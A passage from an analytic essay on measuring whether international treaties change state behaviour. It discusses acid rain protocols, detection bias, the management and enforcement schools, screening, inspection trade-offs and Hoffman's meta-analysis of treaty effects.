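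Isaksen's sulphur result depends heavily on the treaty's assumed start date. Isaksen counted from 1980, and the whole gap had opened by 1985, when states adopted the protocol. Counting from 1987, when the protocol took effect, makes the estimate small and statistically insignificant. Governments may well have started cutting early, because the 1979 convention had already focused on sulphur and the protocol measured cuts from 1980. But Isaksen acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been readier to ratify. France, for instance, was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power for energy security, and Helm and Sprinz's experts expected it to cut sulphur by 65% without any treaty. The acid rain agreements probably did reduce sulphur emissions, but credible estimates range from no detectable effect to a cut of about a fifth.

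Comparing members with outsiders also becomes harder as more states join a treaty. Only a handful of states remain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol. Process tracing doesn't need a control group. The researcher uses memos, minutes and interviews to find out whether the treaty came up before officials made a particular decision, who raised it, and whether raising it made a difference. This can show how a treaty worked in one case, but it gives little idea of how large the effect was across all states, and two researchers may interpret the same records differently.

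### Signs that a treaty has some effect

Even when no single method settles whether a treaty works, some observations are more likely if it has a partial effect than if it has none. The table lists six, each with an alternative explanation that a researcher would have to rule out.

| What to look at | If the treaty has no effect | If it has a partial effect | What else could produce the second result |
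|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | Members and similar non-members follow the same course | Members change course and similar non-members do not | Members were about to change anyway, or some other event affected only them |
| Strength of duties and inspections | States behave much the same under strong and weak rules | Behaviour changes more under stronger rules | States accept strong rules where obeying them is cheap |
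| Prices, delays and concealment | Violators buy openly, at ordinary prices | Violators pay more, wait longer and hide more | Rising demand, poor engineering or fear of attack |
| Abandoned programmes | Private records give only other reasons | Officials weighed the treaty before deciding | Officials used the treaty as a respectable excuse |
| Leaving the treaty | The state behaves as before | The state starts doing what the treaty forbade | It had already changed its mind, and left for that reason |
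| Displacement | Harm does not move | Harm falls under the treaty and rises by less elsewhere | Harm elsewhere rose for unrelated reasons |

The acid rain studies show how hard it can be to interpret a break in trend. The timing of the break is useful evidence of a treaty's effect if the treaty takes effect on a date unrelated to conditions in the member states, but less useful if governments act early or sign only once they have begun to change.

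A link between stronger rules and better outcomes is better evidence that a treaty works when states did not choose how strong their rules were. If every member has to accept inspections of factories above a certain threshold, a researcher can compare factories just above and just below it. Mitchell's comparison of two rules for oil tankers was persuasive for a similar reason, since the same countries faced both rules at the same time. Bias can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If inspectors most often visit the states they suspect most, inspections and violations will occur together even though the inspections prevent violations.

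Prices are useful evidence only alongside the quantities sold. When a ban makes a chemical harder to get, its black-market price should rise and sales should fall. If price and sales rise together, growing demand is the likelier cause. In a weapons programme, delays may matter as much as money. A government that could have bought a machine in six months but spends four years copying it has lost three and a half years, during which others may find out or a new leader may cancel the work. But delay and expense do not show that any government gave up its programme, and national export controls might have caused them without a treaty. Concealment is even weaker evidence of a treaty's effect, because states also hide weapons programmes from enemies who might bomb them.

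Private records written before a government decided to abandon a weapons programme can come close to showing a treaty's effect directly. Public explanations are less reliable, because a president who cancelled a bomb over its cost may prefer to say that the country keeps its word. A cabinet paper that sets out the likely sanctions and recommends cancellation is much stronger evidence. A lack of such records is weak evidence that a treaty had no effect, since the treaty may have kept anyone from proposing a programme in the first place. The states that open their archives are also unlikely to be typical of those that tried to build weapons.

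A state's behaviour after leaving a treaty is ambiguous evidence because governments usually leave for a reason, which may also explain what they do next. Suppose a country withdraws from a ban because of a new threat on its border and starts producing the weapon within a year. The threat would explain both the withdrawal and the production. Even so, the country must have seen some disadvantage in breaking the rules as a member, or it would not have bothered to leave. Stronger evidence that the treaty had an effect would be a member holding back for longer than a non-member facing the same new threat. If a country leaves and does nothing new, the treaty may have been irrelevant, or it may have led the country to dismantle factories that would take years to rebuild.

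Displacement shows that a treaty has changed somebody's behaviour, which counts against the claim that it does nothing, but displacement also reduces the treaty's benefit. If a treaty prevents 300 cases among members and pushes 200 of them into other countries, the world has only 100 fewer cases. Difference in differences would compare the fall of 300 among members with the rise of 200 among non-members and report a reduction of 500. If the treaty's benefits spread to non-members instead, as when a new pollution filter becomes cheap everywhere, the same method will understate the effect. Researchers therefore need to count harm outside the treaty as well as inside it, and preferably draw their comparison group from countries too remote for either kind of spillover. As a check, Isaksen left out nearby countries that had not joined.

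### When better detection looks like failure

Most of these tests depend on counts of violations or victims, and a treaty can distort the counts by improving detection. Suppose a treaty reduces the true number of trafficking cases in a country from 1,000 a year to 700. It also leads the government to train its police, who now detect 30% of cases instead of 10%. Recorded cases more than double, from 100 to 210, even though trafficking has fallen by 30%.

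Dividing the 210 recorded cases by a detection rate of 30% gives 700 real ones, but the detection rate is usually unknown. If the police detect somewhere between 20% and 40% of cases, 210 recorded cases could mean anywhere from 525 to 1,050 real ones. The records would then be consistent with trafficking having nearly halved or slightly increased.

The same problem can make a failing treaty look successful. If the true number of cases stays at 1,000 but traffickers get better at hiding, so that detection drops from 30% to 15%, recorded cases will fall from 300 to 150.

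Something like the first error seems to have misled researchers on human rights, who were puzzled to find that countries that ratified agreements such as the UN Convention Against Torture appeared more likely to abuse human rights than countries that did not. *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017) traces this finding to the reports behind the data. Monitoring groups had become stricter over time, which hid real improvements. Once the analysis allows for this change, ratification is associated with more respect for human rights, not less. The Journalist's Resource, summarising related work, explains that monitors began to look harder, search in more places and classify more acts as abuse. It also notes that the corrected result could mean that the torture convention protects people, that governments which already respected rights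 were more likely to ratify it, or both.

One remedy is to keep the search effort constant. If inspectors visit 200 randomly chosen sites every year and look equally hard each time, a fall in the share of sites with violations is evidence that violations have become less common, regardless of the number of tip-offs. Another is to measure something that doesn't depend on anyone reporting a crime, such as the amount of a banned gas in the air.

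### Combining the evidence

No single observation is decisive, but Bayes' rule shows how much each one should change the odds that a treaty has some effect. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the treaty has some effect divided by its probability if the treaty has none.

Take someone who starts out undecided about a treaty, with even odds. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

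| Observation | Probability if the treaty has a partial effect | Probability if it has no effect | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the treaty has an effect, after this observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' violations fall and similar non-members' do not | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| The fall is larger where inspections are stronger | 50% | 25% | 2 | 86% |
| One state's archives on an abandoned programme never mention the treaty | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 75% |
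| Recorded violations double after a new inspectorate opens | 50% | 50% | 1 | 75% |

Newspapers are most likely to report the observation in the last row, but it isn't evidence for or against the treaty, because the new inspectorate would probably find more violations whether or not the treaty was working. The evidence from the archives counts against the treaty, but only enough to cancel out the inspection evidence in its favor.

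Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent, and the first two may not be. If the states that accepted strong inspections were those that had never wanted the weapon, one selection effect could explain both observations. Dropping the second row lowers the final figure from 75% to 60%.

People's conclusions will also depend on their initial estimates. On the same evidence, a sceptic who began with a 20% estimate that the treaty has some effect would reach 43%, and an optimist who began at 80% would reach 92%. A cabinet paper from another country, showing that its government dropped a weapon mainly because of the treaty, might be ten times as likely if the treaty has some effect as if it has none. That document would raise the sceptic's estimate from 43% to 88%.

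## When does a treaty change what states do?

Most specialists accept that states usually keep the treaties they join, but they disagree about why. If governments generally mean to comply, a treaty mainly needs clear rules and help for members that fall behind. If they comply because the treaties require little of them, a more demanding treaty will also need penalties.

### Management or enforcement?

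In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) defend the first view, which political scientists call the management school. They argue that once a government has joined a treaty, complying is the easy option. Weighing the pros and cons again takes officials' time, and ministries tend to follow existing rules, so it is hard to win support for an outright violation. The government has usually also shaped the terms through years of bargaining among its own departments and with other states.

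Chayes and Chayes think governments seldom break a treaty deliberately. More often, the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes time. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions by 30% it has to pass laws, write regulations and change what power companies do. Even rich countries fall short. Suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's secret nuclear programme, although those countries presumably had the strongest will and ability to control such exports.

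Sanctions are a poor remedy for problems like these because they are expensive and hard to organise, and they do not give a ministry the skills to measure emissions. The management school instead favours settling disputes over what a treaty means, providing money and expertise, and making each member's conduct visible to the others.

A dispute over a Soviet radar shows the appeal and limits of this approach. The 1972 treaty restricting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably within the rule, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the border, and after years of argument admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty survived, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But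 some observers thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviets to go further. Washington had also, in effect, penalised the Soviets by tying progress on later arms agreements to the radar's removal.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. For example, they ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the idea that states tend to comply as a useful working assumption, a more modest claim than the one their critics attack.

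Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but draw the opposite lesson. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, while a rival district has cut none. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in each district, finds equally few, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with little time to practise will play easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, she cannot tell from her count how much rehearsals help.

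Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everyone to break, so most existing treaties are ones that states can keep. A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. If most treaties are shallow, high compliance without penalties doesn't show how states would behave under a deep one.

Some Cold War agreements required little of their members. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

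Two arms treaties are awkward exceptions to the theory that deep agreements need penalties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons in Europe, and the 1991 START treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40%, both without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its past behaviour is a bad guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This is reasonable, but the theory would be very hard to refute if every deep agreement without penalties could be explained away.

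Both schools cite the rule requiring oil tankers to have separate ballast tanks as evidence for their view. Managerial scholars point out that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that a ship detained in port lost its owner about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The case supports both schools, since detention would have deterred nobody if inspectors could not have told which ships to detain.

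### How much cooperation can a threat support?

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100%, the level they would choose without an agreement. They face a prisoners' dilemma, because both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better by keeping its own tariff high, whatever the other does.

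Suppose that the two agree to cut their tariffs by x. Call the benefit to each country in each period B(x), and the extra gain from one period of cheating G(x). After a country cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for n periods, so the cheater loses B(x) in each of them. The model counts a loss in the next period at 0.95 of the same loss now, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5%. The treaty then holds if

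G(x) ≤ B(x) × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The sum in brackets is 0.95 for a one-period punishment, 1.85 for a two-period punishment, and 19 for a permanent one. A permanent punishment can therefore deter a temptation about ten times as large, relative to the treaty's benefit, as a two-period punishment can.

But with the payoffs that Downs and colleagues use, the temptation to cheat rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the temptation. The treaty's benefits rise more slowly. A 5% cut needs a two-period punishment to hold. Even an endless punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19%, which would lower the tariff to about 63%. At that point, cheating is about 55 times as tempting as under the 5% treaty. With any larger cut, each country would do better by cheating once and losing the treaty forever.

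The punishment has to make the cheater lose at least as much as it gained, which may be more or less than the harm to the victim. The punishment doesn't have to be another tariff. A country could cancel a loan or exclude the violator from some other agreement.

The 37% figure depends on the payoffs chosen for the example, so it does not apply to real treaties. The model assumes that each country always suffers from the other's tariff, always wants some protection of its own, and has a single best reply to whatever the other does. It also assumes that both sides recognise cheating when it happens and carry out their threats.

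States often can't tell whether another state has cheated. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, warns that automatic retaliation after a false alarm can set off a spiral of retaliation. Requiring stronger evidence before acting, and then imposing a heavier penalty, is safer. When a treaty has many members, each would also like the others to do the punishing.

For weapons, the model's most serious flaw is its assumption that the victim always survives the first round of cheating and can still retaliate. A secret tariff might only reduce a country's exports, but a secret weapon might leave it unable to punish anyone. The length of the threatened punishment would then be irrelevant, and deterrence would depend on detecting the cheating early.

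The model also holds the payoffs fixed, although new inventions and new governments change them all the time. Downs and colleagues themselves believe that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They recommend enforcement mainly because policymakers know more about how to use it.

### Do deeper treaties have stronger penalties?

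If governments believed the logic of the tariff model, they would attach stronger penalties to deeper treaties. Downs and two colleagues looked for this pattern in fifty environmental agreements that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or domestic penalty.

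The researchers then scored each agreement for enforcement and depth, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two. This strong correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured depth by how much members' behaviour had changed since signing, which includes changes that would have happened without the treaty. Downs calls the measure "admittedly crude".

The correlation does suggest that governments think penalties matter when they take on costly commitments, but it cannot show that they are right. The ideal test would compare many deep treaties that were identical except that only some had penalties. Such pairs hardly exist, precisely because states tend to add penalties to deep treaties. Downs offers weakly enforced fishing agreements as a partial substitute. They were ambitious, and members often broke them. (Later studies covering many more treaties also tend to find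 larger effects where there are enforcement provisions.)

Counting punishments would not settle the matter either, since a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out.

Strict penalties could do harm if they kept states from joining. Downs compared fourteen agreements from the same set that began with broad membership and soft duties to seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical strict agreement had produced more cooperation, even after adjusting for size, and nearly a third of the soft ones seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership in the strict agreements also grew by an average of 308%. This is slight evidence that starting strict is better, since there were only seven strict agreements and small groups have the most room to grow. It does count against the idea that strict treaties must stay small.

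### Constraint or screening?

A deep treaty with good compliance may still have had no effect if the only states that joined were already planning to change. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asks whether treaties constrain states, changing how members behave, or merely screen them, separating states that would have behaved well anyway from the rest.

The test case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday transactions with foreigners. Without that promise, a government short of dollars might stop a shopkeeper from buying them to pay a supplier abroad. States cannot formally withdraw their acceptance, and the IMF does not directly reward those that accept or punish those that refuse.

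Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that governments accept the treaty rule against restricting payments in order to reassure markets, and then keep it because breaking a public promise would damage their reputation. After allowing for measurable differences between countries, Simmons found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to restrict payments.

Von Stein re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. But IMF staff usually encourage a country to sign once it has removed its restrictions, so some of this gap must be a selection effect.

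Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. Once von Stein adjusted for measured differences, these countries behaved during those years much like countries that had already signed. In a statistical model that also tried to adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, signing itself appeared to have little effect.

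A treaty may still have caused changes that a state made before signing. A government that lifts its controls in order to join has responded to the treaty's conditions, just as a student who studies for an entrance exam has responded to the exam, even though the studying stops on the day of admission.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured differences were distributed. When they instead compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they again found a sizeable effect, close to the original. But this comparison does not resolve von Stein's concern about unmeasured differences. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, and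 much of the disagreement is about which assumptions are more plausible.

A new government with different aims is a better test of whether a treaty constrains states than the government that signed it, which may have signed because it already intended to comply. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found that the effect of signing the IMF's Article VIII depended on how the government's position on the left–right scale had shifted.

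A treaty has some value even if it only screens out likely cheaters and doesn't change how its members behave. If joining would hurt a state that plans to cheat, a state that joins reassures its neighbours, who may then arm less. Screening works badly if a government can join and cheat in secret, so it too depends on inspection.

### Can inspectors see enough without seeing too much?

A threat to punish cheating is useless if nobody can detect the cheating, but inspection sometimes prevents an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) note that rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, but hardly ever do. They argue that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival learns how to attack it.

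Suppose a country has fifty military sites. Its rival would have to visit thirty of them to be confident of catching a secret programme, but after visiting more than twenty it would know enough to plan a crippling attack. No number of visits satisfies both sides, so they keep arming even though both would prefer to stop. If satellites can do most of the checking, so that only ten visits are needed, an agreement becomes possible.

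Coe and Vaynman model this argument formally and examine it in three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, and conclude that the trade-off undermined arms control in all three.

A government that refuses inspectors may fear for its security or have something illegal to hide, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Iraq is an especially informative case because it had given up most of its forbidden weapons by the mid-1990s but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors might have shown the United States where Saddam Hussein and his guards were, and fear of that exposure explains much of Iraq's later obstruction better than hiding weapons does.

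For years during the Cold War, the United States insisted on inspectors on Soviet soil. According to Chayes and Chayes, it backed away from this demand when the Soviet Union accepted almost unlimited inspection in 1987, and it also backed away in talks on chemical weapons. This reversal fits the theory well, since inspectors would have visited American sites too.

Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos from above, and Downs credits them with reducing the need for costly and controversial inspections on the ground. But relying on satellites may also have kept the treaties shallow, because governments could safely limit only what they could see from space, and the number of warheads inside each missile was hard to count that way.

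Three large cases cannot show how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman chose them partly for their importance, and rivals that distrust one another have many other reasons not to disarm. A stronger test would be to follow the same rivals as checking compliance became less intrusive, and see whether they then limited weapons they had not limited before.

How much an inspector has to see depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that a technology with both civilian and military uses can still be controlled, depending on how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces.

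If the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, inspectors can recognise it from a distance, and it matters less how common the civilian version is. A missile silo, for example, looks nothing like a civilian building. If the two versions look alike but the technology is confined to a few sites, inspectors have to go inside, where they see little else of value. Uranium enrichment is roughly like this. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but most countries have no enrichment plants.

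A technology is hardest to control when it is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. Inspectors would then have to examine thousands of laboratories, factories or computers, and would learn commercial and military secrets at many of them. Much of biotechnology has this problem, as do proposals to verify limits on AI.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument by rating modern weapons technologies on how alike their military and civilian uses look and how widespread they are in the economy, then comparing the ratings with the history of attempts to control each technology. Agreements were least successful for technologies that rated high on both, as the theory predicts. The pattern is useful, but there are few weapons technologies to compare, and the widespread ones may also be those that armies value most, which could itself explain why agreements on them were less successful.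 The ratings also require judgement, and someone who knows that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors may be quicker to decide that military and civilian biology look alike.

### What should the cases show?

Together, these theories predict that some treaties will work much better than others. The predictions are only useful if researchers judge each condition before looking at the outcome. Otherwise they could call a treaty shallow because states kept it, or a technology impossible to inspect because negotiators failed to agree on inspections.

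| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating costs more than it gains | Deep treaties last only where violators expect to lose more than they gain | States keep a costly ban for decades although violators suffer little |
| Members get help | States that lack money or expertise comply once they receive them, without threats | States that have received ample help keep cheating until someone threatens them |
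| Others can detect cheating in time | Treaties hold where a violation takes years to become dangerous and others can see it early | States keep a valuable ban although they could break it quickly and in secret |
| Inspection is safe | States accept inspectors who would learn little about their defences | Rivals open their most sensitive sites, or refuse checks that would reveal nothing else |
| The technology is easy to separate or confined to few sites | Control is more successful than for widespread technologies whose uses look alike | States verify and keep a ban on a technology used throughout the economy |
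| The treaty constrains its members | Members with a new motive to cheat hold back longer than similar non-members | Both start forbidden work at about the same time |
| Founders set strict rules | Other states join later without weakening the rules | The treaty stays small, or the states outside it continue to cause most of the harm |

Most of these predictions concern what usually happens, so a single exception would not refute them. A state could also obey an unenforced ban because of a taboo, an ally's protection or a lack of interest in the weapon. The most useful cases are those in which the theories make different predictions. If poorer countries gave up a profitable chemical once others paid for substitutes, without any threat of trade restrictions, the management school would have the better explanation. The enforcement school would have the better explanation if governments with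 plenty of money and expertise kept a secret weapons programme until discovery carried serious penalties.

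## What do studies of many treaties find?

Combining every statistical study of every treaty is one way to avoid choosing only cases that suit a conclusion. The best-known attempt, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) by Steven Hoffman's team, found clear success only for treaties on trade and finance.

### From 24,096 records to 53 treaties

Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to pool their results. The pooled results covered 53 treaties. More than 250,000 treaties exist, but many are between two countries, and the synthesis excluded those.

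Pooling results requires a common scale, because one study may measure exports in dollars and another how often police torture prisoners. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the plan the team published in advance, proposed dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies. If the standard deviation of child labour rates is 10 percentage points and a treaty lowers the rate by 5 points, the treaty scores 0.5, which researchers usually call a moderate effect.

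For the synthesis itself, the team converted the results to Z-statistics, according to Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers. A Z-statistic compares an effect with the uncertainty of the estimate:

Z = estimated effect / standard error

Suppose a trade treaty raises exports by 5%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, giving a Z-statistic of 5. An arms treaty that cuts the number of new weapons programmes by 50%, with a standard error of 40 points, has a Z-statistic of only 1.25, which is too low to count as statistically significant even though the effect is ten times as large.

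A Z-statistic shows how confident researchers can be that an effect is not zero, rather than how large it is. This measure favours trade treaties, because governments record imports and exports every year, whereas there are no published yearly figures on secret laboratories. Poor data can't fully explain the weak results for other treaties, though, because many studies of human rights treaties also cover many countries over decades.

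### Results by field

Treaty counts reported in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* add up to the 53 that Poirier mentions:

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement mechanisms | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four |

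The treaties with the best results included the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and those behind the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. GATT was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, two of the largest benefits found in studies of social and civil outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to poorer human rights practices and more child labour.

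Some environmental specialists are also pessimistic. After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argued in *Nature* that most environmental treaties have been ineffective, producing many meetings but little real-world impact, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. They may be right, but a problem that grew under a treaty might have grown faster without one.

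The Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides was among the less successful treaties in the synthesis, but Isaksen later concluded that it had cut emissions considerably. According to the plan for the synthesis, the search for studies ended in July 2014. Unless the team searched again, the synthesis leaves out Isaksen's study and everything else published since.

### The evidence on enforcement

Hoffman's team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: information-sharing rules, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

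The evidence for this recommendation is limited, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. There may be several estimates for each, but more studies of the same two treaties cannot separate the effect of their penalties from the effects of whatever else made them unusual. None of the security treaties studied had enforcement mechanisms, so applying the recommendation to security treaties is an extrapolation.

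The result also depends on what counts as enforcement. Poirier describes it as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. The European Convention on Human Rights, which Down To Earth lists among the treaties with negative results, has a court that can order governments to pay compensation. The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for penalties. If the study included either treaty, the team must have judged that its penalties did not qualify. Because one side of the comparison has only two treaties, reclassifying one or two more could change the result.

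Poirier says trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had formal enforcement. The tariff model suggests one reason, which is that a country can raise its own tariffs again if its partner cheats. This penalises cheating even if the treaty text doesn't mention a penalty. Few countries could respond as easily to a secret germ weapons programme.

The effects also tended to shrink as more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because negotiators had to weaken the text until everyone could accept it. Treaties among fewer countries may also look more effective because like-minded neighbours might have cooperated well without one. The team calls the pattern only suggestive, but if it holds, it is a problem for weapons bans, which need wide membership.

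### How much of this is about weapons?

Very little of the evidence seems to be about weapons, which are only part of the security category. Security, human rights, humanitarian and maritime agreements together total 28, so fewer than 28 are security treaties. The number is probably much lower, since most of the individual treaties that the team discusses outside trade and the environment concern human rights.

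This is partly because Hoffman and colleagues set out to study health and the social conditions that affect it, and included only studies that measured an objective, quantifiable outcome. Their list of conditions includes armed conflict, poverty and water supply, but not the spread of weapons. A study of battle deaths would clearly have qualified, but a study of whether governments started nuclear programmes might not have.

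Leaving out treaties between two countries also removes some of the most closely inspected arms agreements, including New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Most weapons treaties have much weaker oversight. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40% have no oversight at all, not even a procedure for raising concerns. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

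These figures describe the agreements' terms and don't measure their effects. But they show why an average would be a poor guide to a well-designed weapons treaty, since it would mix the few agreements that have inspectors with about fifty that have no oversight. A pessimist can reply that the weak agreements are the kind governments were usually willing to sign, so people proposing a new treaty should not assume it will resemble the best of the old ones.

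The synthesis is therefore weak evidence about dangerous technologies. It gives good reason to doubt that signing a treaty is enough to produce results, but almost no information about how well inspections work at a chemical plant.

### Who signs, and when

Selection effects usually make treaties look more effective than they are. If most studies share this bias and still find no effect, the true record may be worse than the studies suggest. *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) describes another reason studies can overstate what treaties achieve. When human rights scores and ratifications both rise over several decades, a statistical model can link them even if neither affects the other, just as it could link ratifications to television sales.

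The selection effect can be reversed for torture. Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships that practise torture are more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture than those that don't. One-party states torture less because few people dare to defy them, and they have little interest in gestures such as signing a treaty. Dictatorships that allow other parties face more defiance and torture more.

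Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that a ruler who signs the convention and then openly breaks it shows opponents how far he will go to stay in power. Their model predicts that the regimes that torture most are the most likely to sign, and that regimes that sign stay in power longer and face less opposition. They found support for the predictions about survival and opposition in data on real governments.

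In either case, a simple comparison would make the convention look harmful even if it had no effect on torture. Hoffman's team knows about this problem, and studies of the convention contradict each other. The team suggests that authoritarian governments sign such treaties for quick political advantage and face few consequences for breaking them. But this mainly explains who signs. It would explain how a treaty causes harm only if signing also made matters worse, for instance by persuading foreign governments to stop criticising the regime.

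The evidence against the Convention on the Rights of the Child is thin as well. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, mentions only one earlier quantitative analysis of the effects of adopting the convention. In that analysis, Simmons found a weak benefit for measles vaccination and no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Every UN member except the United States has now ratified the convention, so researchers mostly have to compare countries that joined early with countries that joined late. If the early joiners differ in other ways, researchers have no group of countries that never joined to use as a check.

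Comparing members with non-members also works better for some treaties than others. Lower tariffs under a trade agreement mainly benefit its members, so the gains show up as a gap between the two groups. A ban that makes a weapon disreputable everywhere, or stops suppliers from selling it to anyone, may change the behaviour of both groups equally and leave no gap to measure. Hoffman and colleagues listed such spillovers among the biases they planned to check for, but detecting this bias would not let them measure the effect it hides.

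The timing of treaties' effects is harder to interpret. Hoffman's team reports that studies found the largest effects around signing, much smaller ones at ratification, and none when the treaty took legal force. The team infers that negotiations change behaviour through publicity and contact between officials, and that the law itself matters less. That could be true, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, as von Stein argued about the IMF. Or they may change their laws in order to ratify, and a study that only measures changes after ratification would miss that effect.

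### No effect found, or no effect?

A study can easily miss a real effect. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if there is one. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues asked specialists in political science methods what share of studies in their field had at least a 50% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. The average guess was 66%, but the real figure was about 18%. Only about 11% of studies reached the conventional standard of 80% power.

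If a treaty works but each study has only a 20% chance of detecting its effect (20% power), there is about a one-in-three chance that five independent studies will all find no significant effect (0.8^5 is about 0.33). It would be a mistake to count those results as five failures of the treaty.

Low statistical power in the individual studies is not enough to dismiss the synthesis by Hoffman's team, because many small studies together can detect effects that each would miss alone. Journals' tendency to prefer positive findings also supports the team's conclusion, since it should make the pooled results too favourable to treaties.

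But pooling works best when the studies measure roughly the same thing. The plan was to be "liberal" about combining different treaties, populations and outcomes, and then to look for reasons why the results varied. Suppose that three of ten treaties cut the harm they target by 30% and the other seven do nothing. The average cut is 9%, and with results that vary so much, ten treaties may be too few to distinguish 9% from zero. "No measurable effect on average" would then be a fair summary of the ten treaties as a group, but very misleading about the three that worked.

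This problem is extreme in weapons studies. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that so few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's findings.

Poirier and Hoffman concede much of this, writing that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied" and calling for better research. The title *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* mentions only the first of these two very different possibilities. The evidence supports the narrower claim that researchers have not shown that treaties outside trade and finance usually achieve their aims.

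### The tobacco convention

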